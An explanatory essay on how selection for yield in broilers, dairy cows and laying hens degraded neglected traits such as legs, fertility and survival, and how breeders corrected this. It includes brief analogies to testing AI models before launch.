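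When Zuidhof's team dissected the birds, they found no clear difference between the 1957 and 2005 strains in heart weight relative to the carcass, which complicates this account. A heart of normal size could still be inadequate for a body with much more breast muscle, and narrow lung vessels wouldn't show up in the heart's weight. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, supports the mechanism in susceptible birds but warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes heart failure.

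Selection for growth also seems to weaken immune function. A meta-analysis of selection experiments in poultry by van der Most and colleagues (2011) found this effect, but found no consistent effect on growth when birds were selected for stronger immune responses. This suggests that breeders could improve immunity without giving up much growth.

The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth and appetite but have to live long enough to reproduce, and growth and reproduction are negatively correlated. Farms therefore restrict the parents' feed. According to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, this restriction has become more severe over time and, together with selection for lean growth, has left breeding hens with about half the body fat they had thirty years ago. Avian Advice (2003), a newsletter for poultry farmers, points out that breeders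 measure growth, yield and feed conversion in the broilers, although selection on these traits also affects the hens.

### Shared genes and limited resources

These side effects have two common explanations. One is shared genes, as with weight and appetite in cattle. A gene variant that speeds up muscle growth may also change how bone forms. The other is resource allocation theory. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, so whatever it uses for growth it can't use to fight infection or repair tissue.

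Rauw (2012), in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, traces resource allocation theory to Beilharz and colleagues, who argued that natural selection leads animals to divide their resources in the way that maximises overall fitness. Artificial selection for one demanding trait changes this division, leaving the animal fewer resources for unexpected demands. In a widely cited 1998 review, Rauw and colleagues collected cases in broilers, pigs and dairy cattle where higher production came with behavioural, physiological and immunological problems.

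Immune responses use energy. Rauw reports that a fever raises energy needs by 7–15% for each degree of increase in body temperature, and that house sparrows' resting metabolism rose 29% after an injection that triggered an immune response. Breeders may make the conflict worse by selecting for more output and less input at the same time. Rauw and Gomez-Raya (2015), in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*, give the example of young sows bred for lean growth, whose smaller appetites and fat reserves can't support the larger litters they now produce.

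However, feed efficiency doesn't have to come at the expense of health. A bird that reaches market weight in 32 days instead of 101 doesn't need feed to stay warm and alive for the other 69 days, and saving that feed need not take anything from its organs.

Resource allocation also explains the leg lesions rather poorly. If the bones were short of nutrients, a richer diet should have helped, but in Havenstein's experiment it nearly doubled the number of lesions. A mismatch in timing between weight gain and skeletal development looks more plausible. Muir, Groves and Reece (2026), in *Managing health issues in broilers*, note that a broiler reaches its market weight of about 2.3 kg at five weeks, while its skeleton matures at around 25 weeks. This mismatch would also explain why so many practices that slow growth improve walking. The resource theory seems more convincing for immune function,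 where the competing demands on resources are easier to identify.

The two explanations can overlap, since a gene may affect two traits by directing resources from one to the other. Either way, the trade-off appears as an unfavourable genetic covariance in G, and a breeder can calculate the index without knowing the cause. The cause matters more for prediction, because if the traits draw on the same limited resources, the trade-off should be worse where feed is poor or disease is common. A G estimated on a clean, well-supplied breeding farm would then understate the trade-off on ordinary farms.

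### Why the damage was easy to miss

Lameness becomes more common with age, but farmers were slaughtering birds younger and younger, so faults that would have crippled an adult bird had little time to develop. Broilers took 10–12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and take 5–6 weeks now.

In the three Aviagen lines that Kapell and colleagues studied in 2012, heavier birds had slightly fewer deformities of the long leg bones than lighter ones, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.06. But the genetic correlations between weight and deformity were unfavourable, between 0.09 and 0.25. A likely reason for the difference is that deformed birds are less vigorous and gain less weight, which hides the genetic link when looking at the live birds.

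Based on these estimates and the correlated-response formula, selecting on weight alone at intensity 1 would add between 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points of long-bone deformity per generation. Hardly anyone would notice that from one year to the next, but over ten generations it would total between 5 and 9 points if the variances and correlations stayed the same.

Good management also hid the problem. Farms culled lame birds, and Knowles and colleagues found the farms' records of these culls too inconsistent to compare. On Aviagen's breeding farms, hock burn, a skin inflammation on the leg, became so rare that scorers could no longer distinguish susceptible families from resistant ones. To make the differences measurable again, the company began adding fewer fresh wood shavings in April 2010, which made the litter damper and caused more birds to develop the condition.

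The people choosing the parents also bore only part of the harm. Lame birds suffered pain, farmers lost birds, and hatching-egg producers had to manage hungry hens. United Poultry Concerns, an advocacy group, quotes a 1994 estimate by Tom Sullivan of the University of Nebraska that skeletal problems cost American broiler producers $80–120 million a year. But a single broiler is worth so little that farms usually cull a lame one rather than treat it. Muir and colleagues add that companies keep most data on leg problems confidential, and that a selection decision takes about four years to show in commercial flocks.

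Researchers knew about the damage by 1992. Mercer and Hill had published genetic correlations between body weight and leg defects in 1984, and in 1992 Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council warned against selecting for weight gain and feed conversion at the expense of the birds' welfare. The remaining question was how much weight breeders would give the damage when selecting birds.

### The breeders' reply

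Mercer and Hill predicted that programmes selecting for weight would at best hold leg defects at their current level. Aviagen later intensified selection for leg health. Kapell and colleagues followed the same three lines for 25 years, with records on nearly five million birds. Long-bone deformities fell by 0.6–0.9% a year and tibial dyschondroplasia by 0.4–1.2%, while body weight at selection rose by 34–39 g a year. Crooked toes and hock burn fell mainly in the first decade and then stayed low.

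Aviagen discarded every candidate with a visible leg defect. It also used predicted breeding values to find families prone to leg problems, and *Selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* confirms that it combined production and welfare traits in a selection index. Discarding affected birds would probably not have been enough on its own. In the company's line C, long-bone deformity had a heritability of 0.051 and affected 8.6% of birds. The breeder's equation predicts that discarding those birds would lower the rate by about 0.4 percentage points per generation, while selection on weight at intensity 1 would raise it by more than twice as much.

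These results have some weaknesses. All but one of the researchers worked for Aviagen, and the trends are raw counts, not corrected for changes in feed, lighting, litter or the age at scoring. In 2007, a more accurate X-ray device alone caused an apparent jump in tibial dyschondroplasia. Trends in breeding values are more informative because their calculation is meant to remove environmental effects. *Limb Health in Broiler Breeding* presents such trends for five skeletal traits in three lines.

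Even so, several other measurements also suggest improvement. Kapell and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison of three modern lines with unselected controls from 1972. The modern birds were heavier, died at a similar rate and generally had better legs. In the Netherlands, the share of broilers surviving to slaughter rose from 94.8% in 1986 to 96.3% in 2009. Survival depends partly on deaths from heart failure, but better farming may account for much of the gain. Breeders seem to have at least stopped some of the earlier deterioration and reversed part of it.

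A bird with healthy-looking legs can still walk badly. In *Genetics of gait score in broilers*, Kapell, Duggan and colleagues (2025) found genetic correlations of only 0.09 to 0.50 between long-bone deformity and poor gait across four lines. Decades of selection against deformities could therefore leave much of the variation in walking unchanged. Aviagen added gait to its breeding goal in 2011 and scored it on its own eight-level scale because the standard one didn't distinguish well enough between birds that walked fairly well.

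The paper contains the first published heritabilities for broiler gait, between 0.14 and 0.24. The genetic correlation between body weight and poor gait was 0.36–0.48. In the two-trait version of the index, these estimates imply that selecting for body weight alone would worsen gait by 0.09–0.14 standard deviations per generation at intensity 1. To hold gait steady, its economic weight would have to be 1.1 to 1.5 times that of growth, with both traits measured in standard deviations. This is less than the 2.1 calculated for turkeys, so it is feasible to improve both traits if gait counts for more than growth. Aviagen hasn't published the weights it uses, and the paper includes no trend in gait since 2011.

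### Slower-growing birds

Muir and colleagues conclude that selection has reduced leg problems but that fast-growing broilers still walk poorly. They cite a survey of 59 Norwegian flocks of Ross 308 by Kittelsen and colleagues (2017), in which about a quarter of the birds had moderate to severe walking problems at only four weeks old. The Ross 308 is one of the most important descendants of the three lines, so these flocks were related to the birds whose leg deformities Aviagen had been reducing since the 1980s. Given the four-year delay, the survey may have come too early to show much effect from adding gait in 2011. Newer data could show better walking, but companies would have to release them.

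A more direct remedy is to breed birds that grow more slowly. Muir and colleagues report that the small cylinders of bone in the leg shafts fill out more completely in slower-growing broilers. The bone of fast-growing birds also contains many large blood vessels, which probably make it more porous. These differences support the timing explanation, although stronger-looking bone is only indirect evidence that a bird will walk well.

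The main objection to slower growth is the cost. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018) models a bird that reaches 2.2 kg at 56 days instead of about 35, and estimates that it needs 27% more feed energy. Feed makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of producing a chicken, so if feed costs rose in proportion, the bird would cost about 18% more to produce, excluding the cost of the extra weeks in the barn. The same model suggests that pushing growth to its biological limit would bring slaughter forward by only 1.2 days and save 8% of feed energy. This remaining gain is fairly small, which weakens the economic case for continuing to select so heavily for faster growth.

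### Detecting a similar fault in an AI model

A launch panel (the people who approve a model's release) would need to test qualities outside the launch score to catch a fault like this. It should also keep an old model and run it beside each candidate on the same questions, as Havenstein did with the 1957 strain, because comparing each candidate only with its predecessor could make a long decline look like a series of negligible changes. Some tests would have to follow users for weeks, because a model that seems helpful in one conversation may still encourage a bad habit over many. Others should run without the system prompt and filters, for the same reason that Aviagen put down fewer wood shavings. The panel would also need reports from people who are affected by the model but don't choose or pay for it, since customer ratings would leave out their losses.

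## Dairy cows: fertility in the United States and in Norway

A dairy cow starts giving milk when she has a calf and gives less as the months pass, so farmers usually want her pregnant again within a few months. American breeders selected Holsteins, the country's main dairy breed, for milk yield over several decades, and the cows became harder to get pregnant. This case is easier to reconstruct than that of the broilers' legs because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its index weights from the start, and its fertility evaluations draw on more than 40 million calvings since 1960.

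### Three decades of selecting mainly for yield

USDA introduced its first economic index in 1971, using only milk and fat. It added protein in 1977. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, describes what followed. In 1994 USDA launched Net Merit, which added productive life (how long a cow stays in the herd) and somatic cell score (a count of cells in the milk that rises with udder infection). It added body conformation in 2000 and cow fertility in August 2003. USDA (2025) gives the share of total emphasis that each trait has received:

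| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Productive life | Daughter pregnancy rate | Conception rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | – | – | – |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | – | – |
| 2000 | 62% | 14% | – | – |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% | – |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% | – |
| 2014 | 43% | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| 2021 | 39% | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| 2025 | 39% | 12% | 3% | 3% |

Daughter pregnancy rate is the main American measure of cow fertility. A cow that isn't pregnant comes into heat about every 21 days, and the pregnancy rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, calculate it from days open, the number of days between calving and the next conception:

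pregnancy rate = 21 / (days open − voluntary waiting period + 11)

The voluntary waiting period is the time after calving when the farmer chooses not to inseminate. With a 60-day wait, a herd averaging 154 days open has a pregnancy rate of 20%, and one averaging 133 days open has a rate of 25%. The relationship between days open and pregnancy rate is a curve, but for the national evaluation the researchers replaced it with a straight line, 0.25 × (233 − days open), so each additional percentage point corresponds to four fewer days open.

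Bulls don't get pregnant, so breeders judge them by their daughters. A bull's published figure is his predicted transmitting ability, which is half his breeding value because a calf gets half its genes from each parent.

### How far fertility fell

Between 1964 and 2004, the average Holstein's annual milk yield rose from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. Cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive in 2004 than in 1964, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). VanRaden reports that during the 1990s, the average breeding value for daughter pregnancy rate fell by 1.0 point, while the breeding value for milk rose by 1,092 kg.

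Some of the lost fertility came from changes on farms. VanRaden and colleagues estimated that the genetic trend explained only about 40% of the rise in days open over four decades. At that rate, breeding would account for about 12 of the 30 days.

Evidence from a herd at the University of Minnesota suggests that genetics accounts for a larger share of the decline in fertility. Since 1964, the university has kept one line of Holsteins without selection and another selected for milk. Ma and colleagues report that milk yield and pregnancy rate held steady in the unselected line, while both followed the national trends in the selected line. The two lines had the same management, so management can't explain the difference between them. But a single herd can't show how much of the national decline came from changes on other farms.

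Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of the unselected line with that of contemporary Holsteins. At about 41% of the markers they examined, the frequency of a gene variant had changed by at least 0.10 after 40 years of selection. More of this change happened in the first 20 years than in the second 20, which is consistent with breeders selecting on fewer traits in the early period. The regions under selection contained or lay near 198 genes with known roles in fertility, but this is weak evidence because many genes have some role in reproduction. The correlation between the markers' effects on milk and on pregnancy rate is more telling, because it was more strongly negative in these regions than across the genome as a whole.

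### Why the decline was hard to see

Days open has a heritability of about 0.04. VanRaden and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.38 between days open and milk yield, but a phenotypic correlation of only 0.11, so the genetic link was hard to see in the cows' measured traits, as with weight and gait in turkeys.

The change in each generation was also tiny compared with the differences between cows. The time from calving to last insemination, which is nearly the same as days open, has a standard deviation of 75 days. With a heritability of 0.04, the standard deviation of breeding values is 15 days. Milk has a heritability of 0.264 in the same study, so selecting on milk alone at intensity 1 adds

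√0.264 × 0.38 × 15 = 2.9 days per generation.

In a herd of 100 cows, chance alone moves the yearly average by about 7.5 days in either direction. No farmer could have detected a rise of three days per generation, but over ten generations it would add up to a month.

A trait with low heritability can still be a good target for selection, because the genetic differences between animals can be large. Fifteen days is a large difference between cows. Low heritability makes it harder to find out which bulls carry the better genes. For a bull with n tested daughters, the usual formula for reliability is n / (n + (4 − h²)/h²). A hundred daughters give a reliability of 89% for a trait with a heritability of 0.30, the official figure for yield, but only 50% for one with a heritability of 0.04.

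USDA had no national database of all inseminations until 2003 and didn't evaluate cow fertility until that year, by which time at least 13 other countries did. Meanwhile, new tools such as hormone treatments that bring cows into heat on a chosen day kept herds breeding while their genes for fertility got worse. In 1986 the geneticist A. E. Freeman had predicted that continued selection for production might depress reproduction until breeders had to select for fertility. Freeman also asked whether physiologists would develop techniques that made such selection unnecessary. Physiologists did develop new techniques, but fertility kept falling.

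### What the new weights did

The genetic decline in Holstein fertility almost stopped after 1994, nine years before fertility entered the index, probably because USDA had begun to select for productive life, and so indirectly for fertility. Farmers often sell cows that fail to get pregnant, so bulls whose daughters stay in the herd tend to have fertile daughters. VanRaden and colleagues put the genetic correlation between productive life and days open at −0.59.

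VanRaden found no correlation between the 2000 version of Net Merit and daughter pregnancy rate, so selecting on that index could stop the decline in fertility but not reverse it. The 2003 version had a correlation of 0.15. He expected selection on it to raise the pregnancy rate by 1.0 point over the next decade, as much as it had fallen in the 1990s.

Breeders gave up some gain in yield to improve fertility. The correlation of protein with the index fell from 0.81 to 0.74 and that of milk from 0.68 to 0.58, so at the same intensity of selection protein would improve about 9% more slowly and milk about 15% more slowly. Fat would hardly be affected. These figures overstate the effect of selecting for fertility, because USDA added calving ease and revised other weights at the same time. VanRaden still expected total merit to improve 2% faster, which he valued at $5 million a year.

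The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, the industry body that now runs the national evaluations, dates the start of the recovery to the early 2000s in *Impact on U.S. Dairy* and credits direct selection for pregnancy rate. Direct selection had little time to take effect by then, because a calf conceived after August 2003 was born in 2004 at the earliest and had her own first calf about two years later. Any improvement before that first calving must have come from selection for productive life or from better management.

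### What genomic selection added

Before 2009, a breeding company had to wait until a young bull's daughters had calved and been milked before it knew much about his merit. In genomic selection, geneticists estimate the effects of thousands of DNA markers from bulls that already have many tested daughters, then use those estimates to predict a calf's breeding values from a tissue sample. USDA released the first official genomic evaluations in January 2009.

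The waiting time shrank quickly. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that the average age of a bull's sire when the bull was born fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5. The age of a bull's dam fell from about 4 years to nearly 2.5. Genetic gain per year rose by roughly 50–100% for yield traits, and became three to four times as fast for traits of low heritability. The trends for fertility, lifespan and udder health went from close to zero to large and favourable. (A multiple of something close to zero is an unstable number, so the direction is better evidence here than the "three to four times".)

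*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) lists the superiority of the chosen parents and their ages for four groups: sires of bulls, dams of bulls, sires of cows and dams of cows. Annual gain is the sum of the four superiorities divided by the sum of the four ages. For Holsteins, this was $845 / 21.0 = $40 a year for 2006–2010 and $1,290 / 14.9 = $87 a year for 2011–2016. Younger parents raised the gain by a factor of 1.4, and stricter or more accurate selection raised it by a factor of 1.5. Cole reports in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that the rate of gain for protein has since almost doubled in Holstein bulls, and that the ages of parents are now close to their biological minimum.

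The data can't show how much of the improvement in fertility came from the economic weights and how much from genomic selection, because USDA raised the emphasis on pregnancy rate to 9% in 2006 and 11% in 2010, just as genomic selection arrived. The dates roughly suggest that the weights turned the trend around and genomic selection sped it up, but the two effects aren't independent. More accurate predictions make bulls differ more in their predicted fertility, so the same dollar weight has more influence on which bulls breeders choose. Similarly, in the flock selected for growth and legs, raising the heritability of leg health from 0.1 to 0.4 turned a decline into an improvement with no change in the economic weights.

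The cows have become more fertile. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* gives an average of 409 days between calvings for Holsteins whose interval began in 2009. A later edition gives 396 days and shows that inseminations per conception fell from 2.5 to 2.0 over eleven years. These averages reflect better management as well as better genes (Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, 2016).

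Faster selection also speeds up the decline of any trait the index leaves out. Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, list informal industry reports of short teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle. These reports are weak evidence of a trend, but they are a reason to start measuring those traits.

### Where a weight of $6 comes from

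Net Merit is an estimate of lifetime profit in dollars, compared with an average cow born in 2020. To score a bull, USDA multiplies his predicted transmitting ability for each trait by the trait's economic weight in dollars and adds the results. For daughter pregnancy rate, the 2025 calculation of that weight runs as follows:

- Each extra day open costs $0.75, because the lactation becomes longer or shorter than the most profitable length. One point of pregnancy rate saves four days, or $3.00 per lactation.
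- Some farmers choose a different waiting period for each cow, so part of the difference in days open reflects their decisions and not fertility. USDA moves $0.80 to cow conception rate for this reason, leaving $2.20.
- Cows average 2.7 lactations, but farmers have already decided to cull about 30% of them before the last one and don't inseminate them again. That leaves 2.4 lactations, and 2.4 × $2.20 = $5.28.
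- A point also brings about 0.3% more calves per lifetime. At $400 a calf this adds $1.20.

The total is $6.48, which USDA enters in the index as $6.

In 2003 the value was $17. VanRaden's calculation then included the costs of heat detection, semen, insemination and pregnancy checks, which together came to nearly as much as the $0.75 a day for lost profit. Most of those costs are now counted under cow conception rate, which has its own value of $4.30 per point. The benefit of keeping a fertile cow for longer is counted under productive life, at $30 a month. The fall from $17 to $6 mostly reflects the rule that each weight must leave out whatever another trait already covers, so it doesn't mean that USDA thinks fertility matters only a third as much.

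The index omits other benefits entirely because USDA counts only direct effects on herd profit. USDA states that it gives animal welfare no monetary value, and it acknowledges that traits such as disease resistance may benefit consumers in ways the calculation leaves out. When a cow has an infected udder, the index includes the farmer's costs for treatment and discarded milk but not the cow's pain.

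Net Merit also departs from the full Smith-Hazel method, which requires analysing all the traits jointly. USDA analyses traits jointly within some groups, such as the fertility traits, but doesn't analyse all the groups together. Information about a bull's yield therefore doesn't improve the prediction of his fertility.

### A positive weight and a predicted decline

The 2025 report, which USDA updated in February 2026, includes a forecast for every trait. USDA takes the correlation between the trait and Net Merit among young Holstein females, multiplies it by the standard deviation of the trait's predictions, and multiplies again by 0.35, the expected yearly gain in standard deviations of Net Merit. Multiplying by 20 turns this into a change in breeding value per decade. For daughter pregnancy rate:

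−0.021 × 1.37 × 0.35 × 20 = −0.20 points

| Trait | Value per unit | Emphasis | Correlation with Net Merit | Predicted change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | $5.01 | 31.8% | 0.78 | +137 lb |
| Protein | $3.33 | 13.0% | 0.67 | +71 lb |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | $6.00 | 2.1% | −0.02 | −0.2 points |
| Cow conception rate | $4.30 | 1.8% | 0.19 | +2.2 points |
| Heifer conception rate | $1.50 | 0.5% | 0.26 | +2.3 points |
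| Feet and legs | $3.00 | 0.4% | −0.09 | −0.3 points |

(The emphasis on pregnancy rate is 2.1% here and 3% in the historical table because USDA measures emphasis by the spread of current predictions, and the historical shares by the spread of true genetic merit.)

Pregnancy rate and the score for feet and legs both have positive weights in the index, which thousands of farms use, but USDA expects both to get slightly worse. The worked example of growth and legs had the same result. Fat and protein dominate the ranking, and pregnancy rate has an unfavourable genetic correlation with yield that its $6 weight doesn't quite offset.

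The decline hardly matters under the index's weights. A fall of 0.2 points in pregnancy rate is less than one extra day open. At $6 a point, it costs about $1.20 per cow over ten years, while USDA expects the breeding value for Net Merit to rise by about $1,200 over the same period. If the standard deviation of Net Merit is $228, a weight of about $9.50 would be enough to hold pregnancy rate steady.

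The outcome also depends on the weights of the other traits. USDA publishes three variants of Net Merit for different kinds of farm. Fluid Merit, for farms that sell drinking milk, has the same $6 weight on pregnancy rate but gives more weight to milk volume, and its correlation with pregnancy rate is −0.05. Grazing Merit is for herds on pasture. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Lifetime Merit Indexes* explains that these herds often calve in one season, so a cow that conceives late causes more trouble. Grazing Merit gives pregnancy rate a weight of $17.30 and 5.6% of the emphasis, and its correlation with pregnancy rate is +0.04. With the same yearly gain, pregnancy rate would rise by about 0.4 points per decade.

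USDA's table is a useful model for a launch panel, because it sets the predicted change in each trait beside the trait's weight.

### When the measurement changes

Pregnancy rate falls while cow conception rate rises by two points, which is odd because the two traits share most of their genes. One possible reason is that farmers often wait longer before inseminating a high-yielding cow. The old formula assumed that every farm waited 50 days, with 20 days' grace, so a farmer who chose to wait longer could make the cow look less fertile, and this would count against her sire.

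The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding changed the formula in August 2026, after a two-year review. The council's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) lists the problems that prompted the change. Genetic trends were moving in unexpected directions for traits that farmers selected heavily, and evaluations for more than 55% of bulls fell at every update between December 2023 and December 2024. The new formula estimates the waiting period separately for each herd and year, and for first and later lactations. The estimated heritability of pregnancy rate rose from 1.4% to 2.9%, and its genetic correlation with cow conception rate rose from 0.86 to 0.94.

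The estimated genetic trend also changed, from flat or downward in the old system to upward in the new one. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) explains that this happened because the old model attributed some effects of management to genes, not because the cows' biology suddenly improved. The average for young genomic Holstein bulls rose from −0.60 to +0.67, partly because the scale changed.

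USDA made its forecast of −0.2 points with the old evaluations, so the forecast may well have the wrong sign. If pregnancy rate were linked to Net Merit only through what it shares with cow conception rate, its correlation with Net Merit would be about 0.94 × 0.19 = 0.18, and pregnancy rate would rise. This estimate is rough because pregnancy rate also depends on how soon a cow comes into heat after calving. The new formula still can't correct for farmers who set a different waiting period for each cow. The evidence for the earlier decline doesn't depend on the old formula alone, since the Minnesota lines diverged under the same management.

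The dollar weights stayed the same in August 2026, but bulls' Net Merit scores changed because their fertility predictions changed. The Council recalculated the figures for earlier generations with the new formula, so it knows that the trend changed and not just the latest figures. Similarly, a developer who replaces an honesty test would need to run the new version on archived models to find out whether the trend across models changed.

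### The Scandinavian alternative

American breeders could have acted earlier. VanRaden notes that before 1994 only Scandinavian countries had health traits in their national indexes, and that Sweden's index already covered 12 traits in 1975. Breeders of the Norwegian Red, Norway's main dairy breed, have included fertility and udder health in their breeding goal since the 1970s.

Norwegian breeders selected for fertility using a weaker measurement than the one the Americans eventually adopted. According to VanRaden and colleagues, Norway was among the countries that judged fertility only by whether a cow's first insemination appeared to succeed. Such measures have a heritability of 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.02, a bull needs about 200 daughters to reach a reliability of 50%. Low heritability therefore made selection for fertility slow and demanding, but breeders could still select for it.

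In Norway, Bjørg Heringstad and colleagues also tested the conflict between yield and udder health by experiment, comparing a line of cows selected for protein yield with a line selected against mastitis, or udder infection. The two lines diverged genetically, with more mastitis in the line selected for protein. The experiment resembles the Minnesota herd more than a national trend because it separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes on farms.

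It is harder to establish how much milk farmers give up under such a policy. Comparing Norwegian Reds with Holsteins doesn't isolate its effect, because the breeds, the feed and the farms all differ. The emphasis each index places on different traits gives a rough idea of the choice. In VanRaden's 2004 comparison of Holstein indexes, Sweden gave protein 21% of the emphasis, fertility 10% and udder health 12%, while the United States gave them 33%, 7% and 9%.

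The American estimates can also be used to calculate how much of the gain in milk breeders lose by holding days open constant. With a genetic correlation of 0.38, they would lose 1 − √(1 − 0.38²), or about 7.5%, if they knew every animal's breeding values exactly, and about 36% if they had only one record of each trait per cow. With records from large groups of daughters, the actual loss is somewhere in between, and genomic predictions reduce it further. A breeder in the 1970s would therefore have had to give up more milk than a breeder does today to hold days open constant.

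## Laying hens: the best individual and the best group

Breeders improved broilers' legs and cows' fertility by recording the neglected trait and giving it enough weight in the index. In both cases, the problem appeared in the animal that carried the genes for it. A hen in a shared cage may lay well partly because she pecks the others or drives them from the feed, and the damage shows up in her cage-mates' records instead of her own. A breeder who scores each hen on her own performance can't correct this by changing the weights, because the score doesn't measure her effect on the others.

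Hens peck at each other's feathers, and this can turn into cannibalism. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, say the standard American cage holds five to nine hens, each with 412–438 cm² of floor, about two-thirds of a sheet of A4 paper. Farmers keep deaths down by trimming beaks and dimming the lights.

### Selecting whole cages

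*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, housed the daughters of each sire together in a cage, with their beaks intact, and selected or rejected each family as a whole based on its cage's performance. He also bred an unselected control line of about the same size and housed those hens in single cages.

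Annual mortality in the selected line did fall from 68% in generation 2 to 8.8% in generation 6, as is usually reported. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, and the daily laying rate of living hens rose from 52% to 68%. At the old laying rate, a hen that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs, so longer survival explains roughly 90 of the 146 extra eggs.

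In generation 6, mortality in the shared cages was about the same as the 9.1% in the control line's single cages, so sharing a cage apparently no longer raised the risk of death. But Muir had no unselected hens in shared cages, so we can't tell from these figures whether the improvement came from selection or from changes in the barn between years. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by generation 3, which surprised Muir and is a reason to want a direct comparison.

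Muir and his colleague Craig later compared three lines under equal conditions: the group-selected hens, the unselected control, and a commercial line from the same original stock. The breeding company had spent the intervening 20 years selecting the commercial line for production in single cages. In the trial, all the hens lived in 12-bird cages under full light, with their beaks intact. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the controls and 89% of the commercial hens. Group selection therefore cut mortality by 34 percentage points relative to the control, which is less than the fall from 68% to 8.8% suggests but still very large.

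The ranking for egg production depended on how many hens shared a cage. In single cages the commercial hens laid the most, followed by the group-selected hens and then the controls. In 12-bird cages the group-selected hens laid more than either of the other lines. The company that bred the commercial hens had improved what it measured, but its hens had also become more dangerous to each other. Far fewer of the commercial hens would have died on farms that trim beaks and dim the lights.

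### Direct and social effects

Theory had predicted this kind of failure decades earlier. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, split an animal's genetic contribution into a direct effect on its own performance and an "associate" effect on the others in its group, which breeders now usually call a social effect. In a cage of n hens,

a hen's record = her direct effect + the social effects of her n − 1 cage-mates + environment

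Her own social effect is missing from this sum, but it appears n − 1 times in other hens' records. Her total breeding value is therefore

TBV = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect on each cage-mate

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, credit this formula to several papers, including a 2007 paper by Piter Bijma and colleagues.

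Suppose four hens share a cage, an average hen lays 200 eggs a year, and there are no environmental differences. The figures are invented.

| Hen | Direct effect | Effect on each cage-mate | Her own record | Total breeding value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | −15 | 237 | −15 |
| B | +5 | 0 | 197 | +5 |
| C | 0 | +2 | 190 | +6 |
| D | −5 | +5 | 182 | +10 |

Hen A has the best record by 40 eggs, yet the cage would produce 15 more eggs with an average hen in her place. Ranking the hens by total breeding value reverses the order. Each hen would lay 185 eggs in a cage of hens genetically like A and 210 in a cage of hens genetically like D. Housed alone, A would lay 230 eggs and D would lay 195.

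For unrelated cage-mates, the response to selecting hens on their own records is

response = i × [σ²_D + (n − 1)σ_DS] / σ_P

where σ²_D is the variance of direct effects, σ_DS is the covariance between a hen's direct and social effects, and σ_P is the standard deviation of the records. If hens that do well tend to harm others, σ_DS is negative, and the whole response can be negative too. In a cage of nine, this happens once σ_DS is below minus one-eighth of σ²_D. Selecting for more eggs then produces fewer eggs.

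This is consistent with the Smith-Hazel index, which can treat direct and social effects as two traits with economic weights of 1 and n − 1. A breeder who can measure both can rank hens on both. Griffing (1969), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups*, derived an index of direct and associate values that never lowers the expected population average. But single-cage records don't measure social effects. Some trait recorded in single cages, such as fearfulness, might be correlated with pecking and could replace the social effect in the index, but a breeder would have to watch hens in groups to discover the correlation.

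Cages of relatives solve much of the problem without anyone having to record pecking. A hen with genes for pecking then lives with sisters that carry many of the same genes, so her own record suffers from them. Ellen and colleagues calculated the expected change in survival for crossbred hens, in days per generation at intensity 1:

| | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
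| Select the hens that live longest | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Select the cages with the best average | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups* tested whether quail respond differently to selection when they are caged with relatives. The experiment used the same statistical method to select for body weight in two populations. The only difference was whether the birds shared cages with relatives or with random cage-mates. Weight rose by 1.30 g per round of selection among birds caged with relatives, but by only 0.13 g among the others, which is indistinguishable from zero.

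### Commercial lines and other remedies

Selection on individual records doesn't always backfire. Ellen and colleagues report that the correlation between direct and social effects on survival in purebred hens ranged from −0.31 to 0.18 and was never clearly different from zero. In crossbreds, it ranged from −0.83 to −0.37. They calculated that choosing the longest-lived purebreds would add 9.7 days of survival per generation at a selection intensity of 1, even with unrelated cage-mates. A breeder therefore has to find out whether individual selection would backfire in a given line.

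A trial inside a commercial breeding programme produced much smaller gains than Muir's. Over six generations, researchers kept the candidates in individual cages and chose them by how long their relatives, whose beaks were intact, survived in small family cages. In the three generations that allowed a comparison, hens bred for high survival lived 26 to 29 days longer than hens bred for low survival. Compared with the unselected control, the high-survival hens lived 13 days longer in generation 1, 12 days less in generation 5 and 19 days longer in generation 6. Ellen and colleagues attribute the modest gains mainly to weak selection, because survival data become available late in a hen's life and the company had to choose parents before it had most of them.

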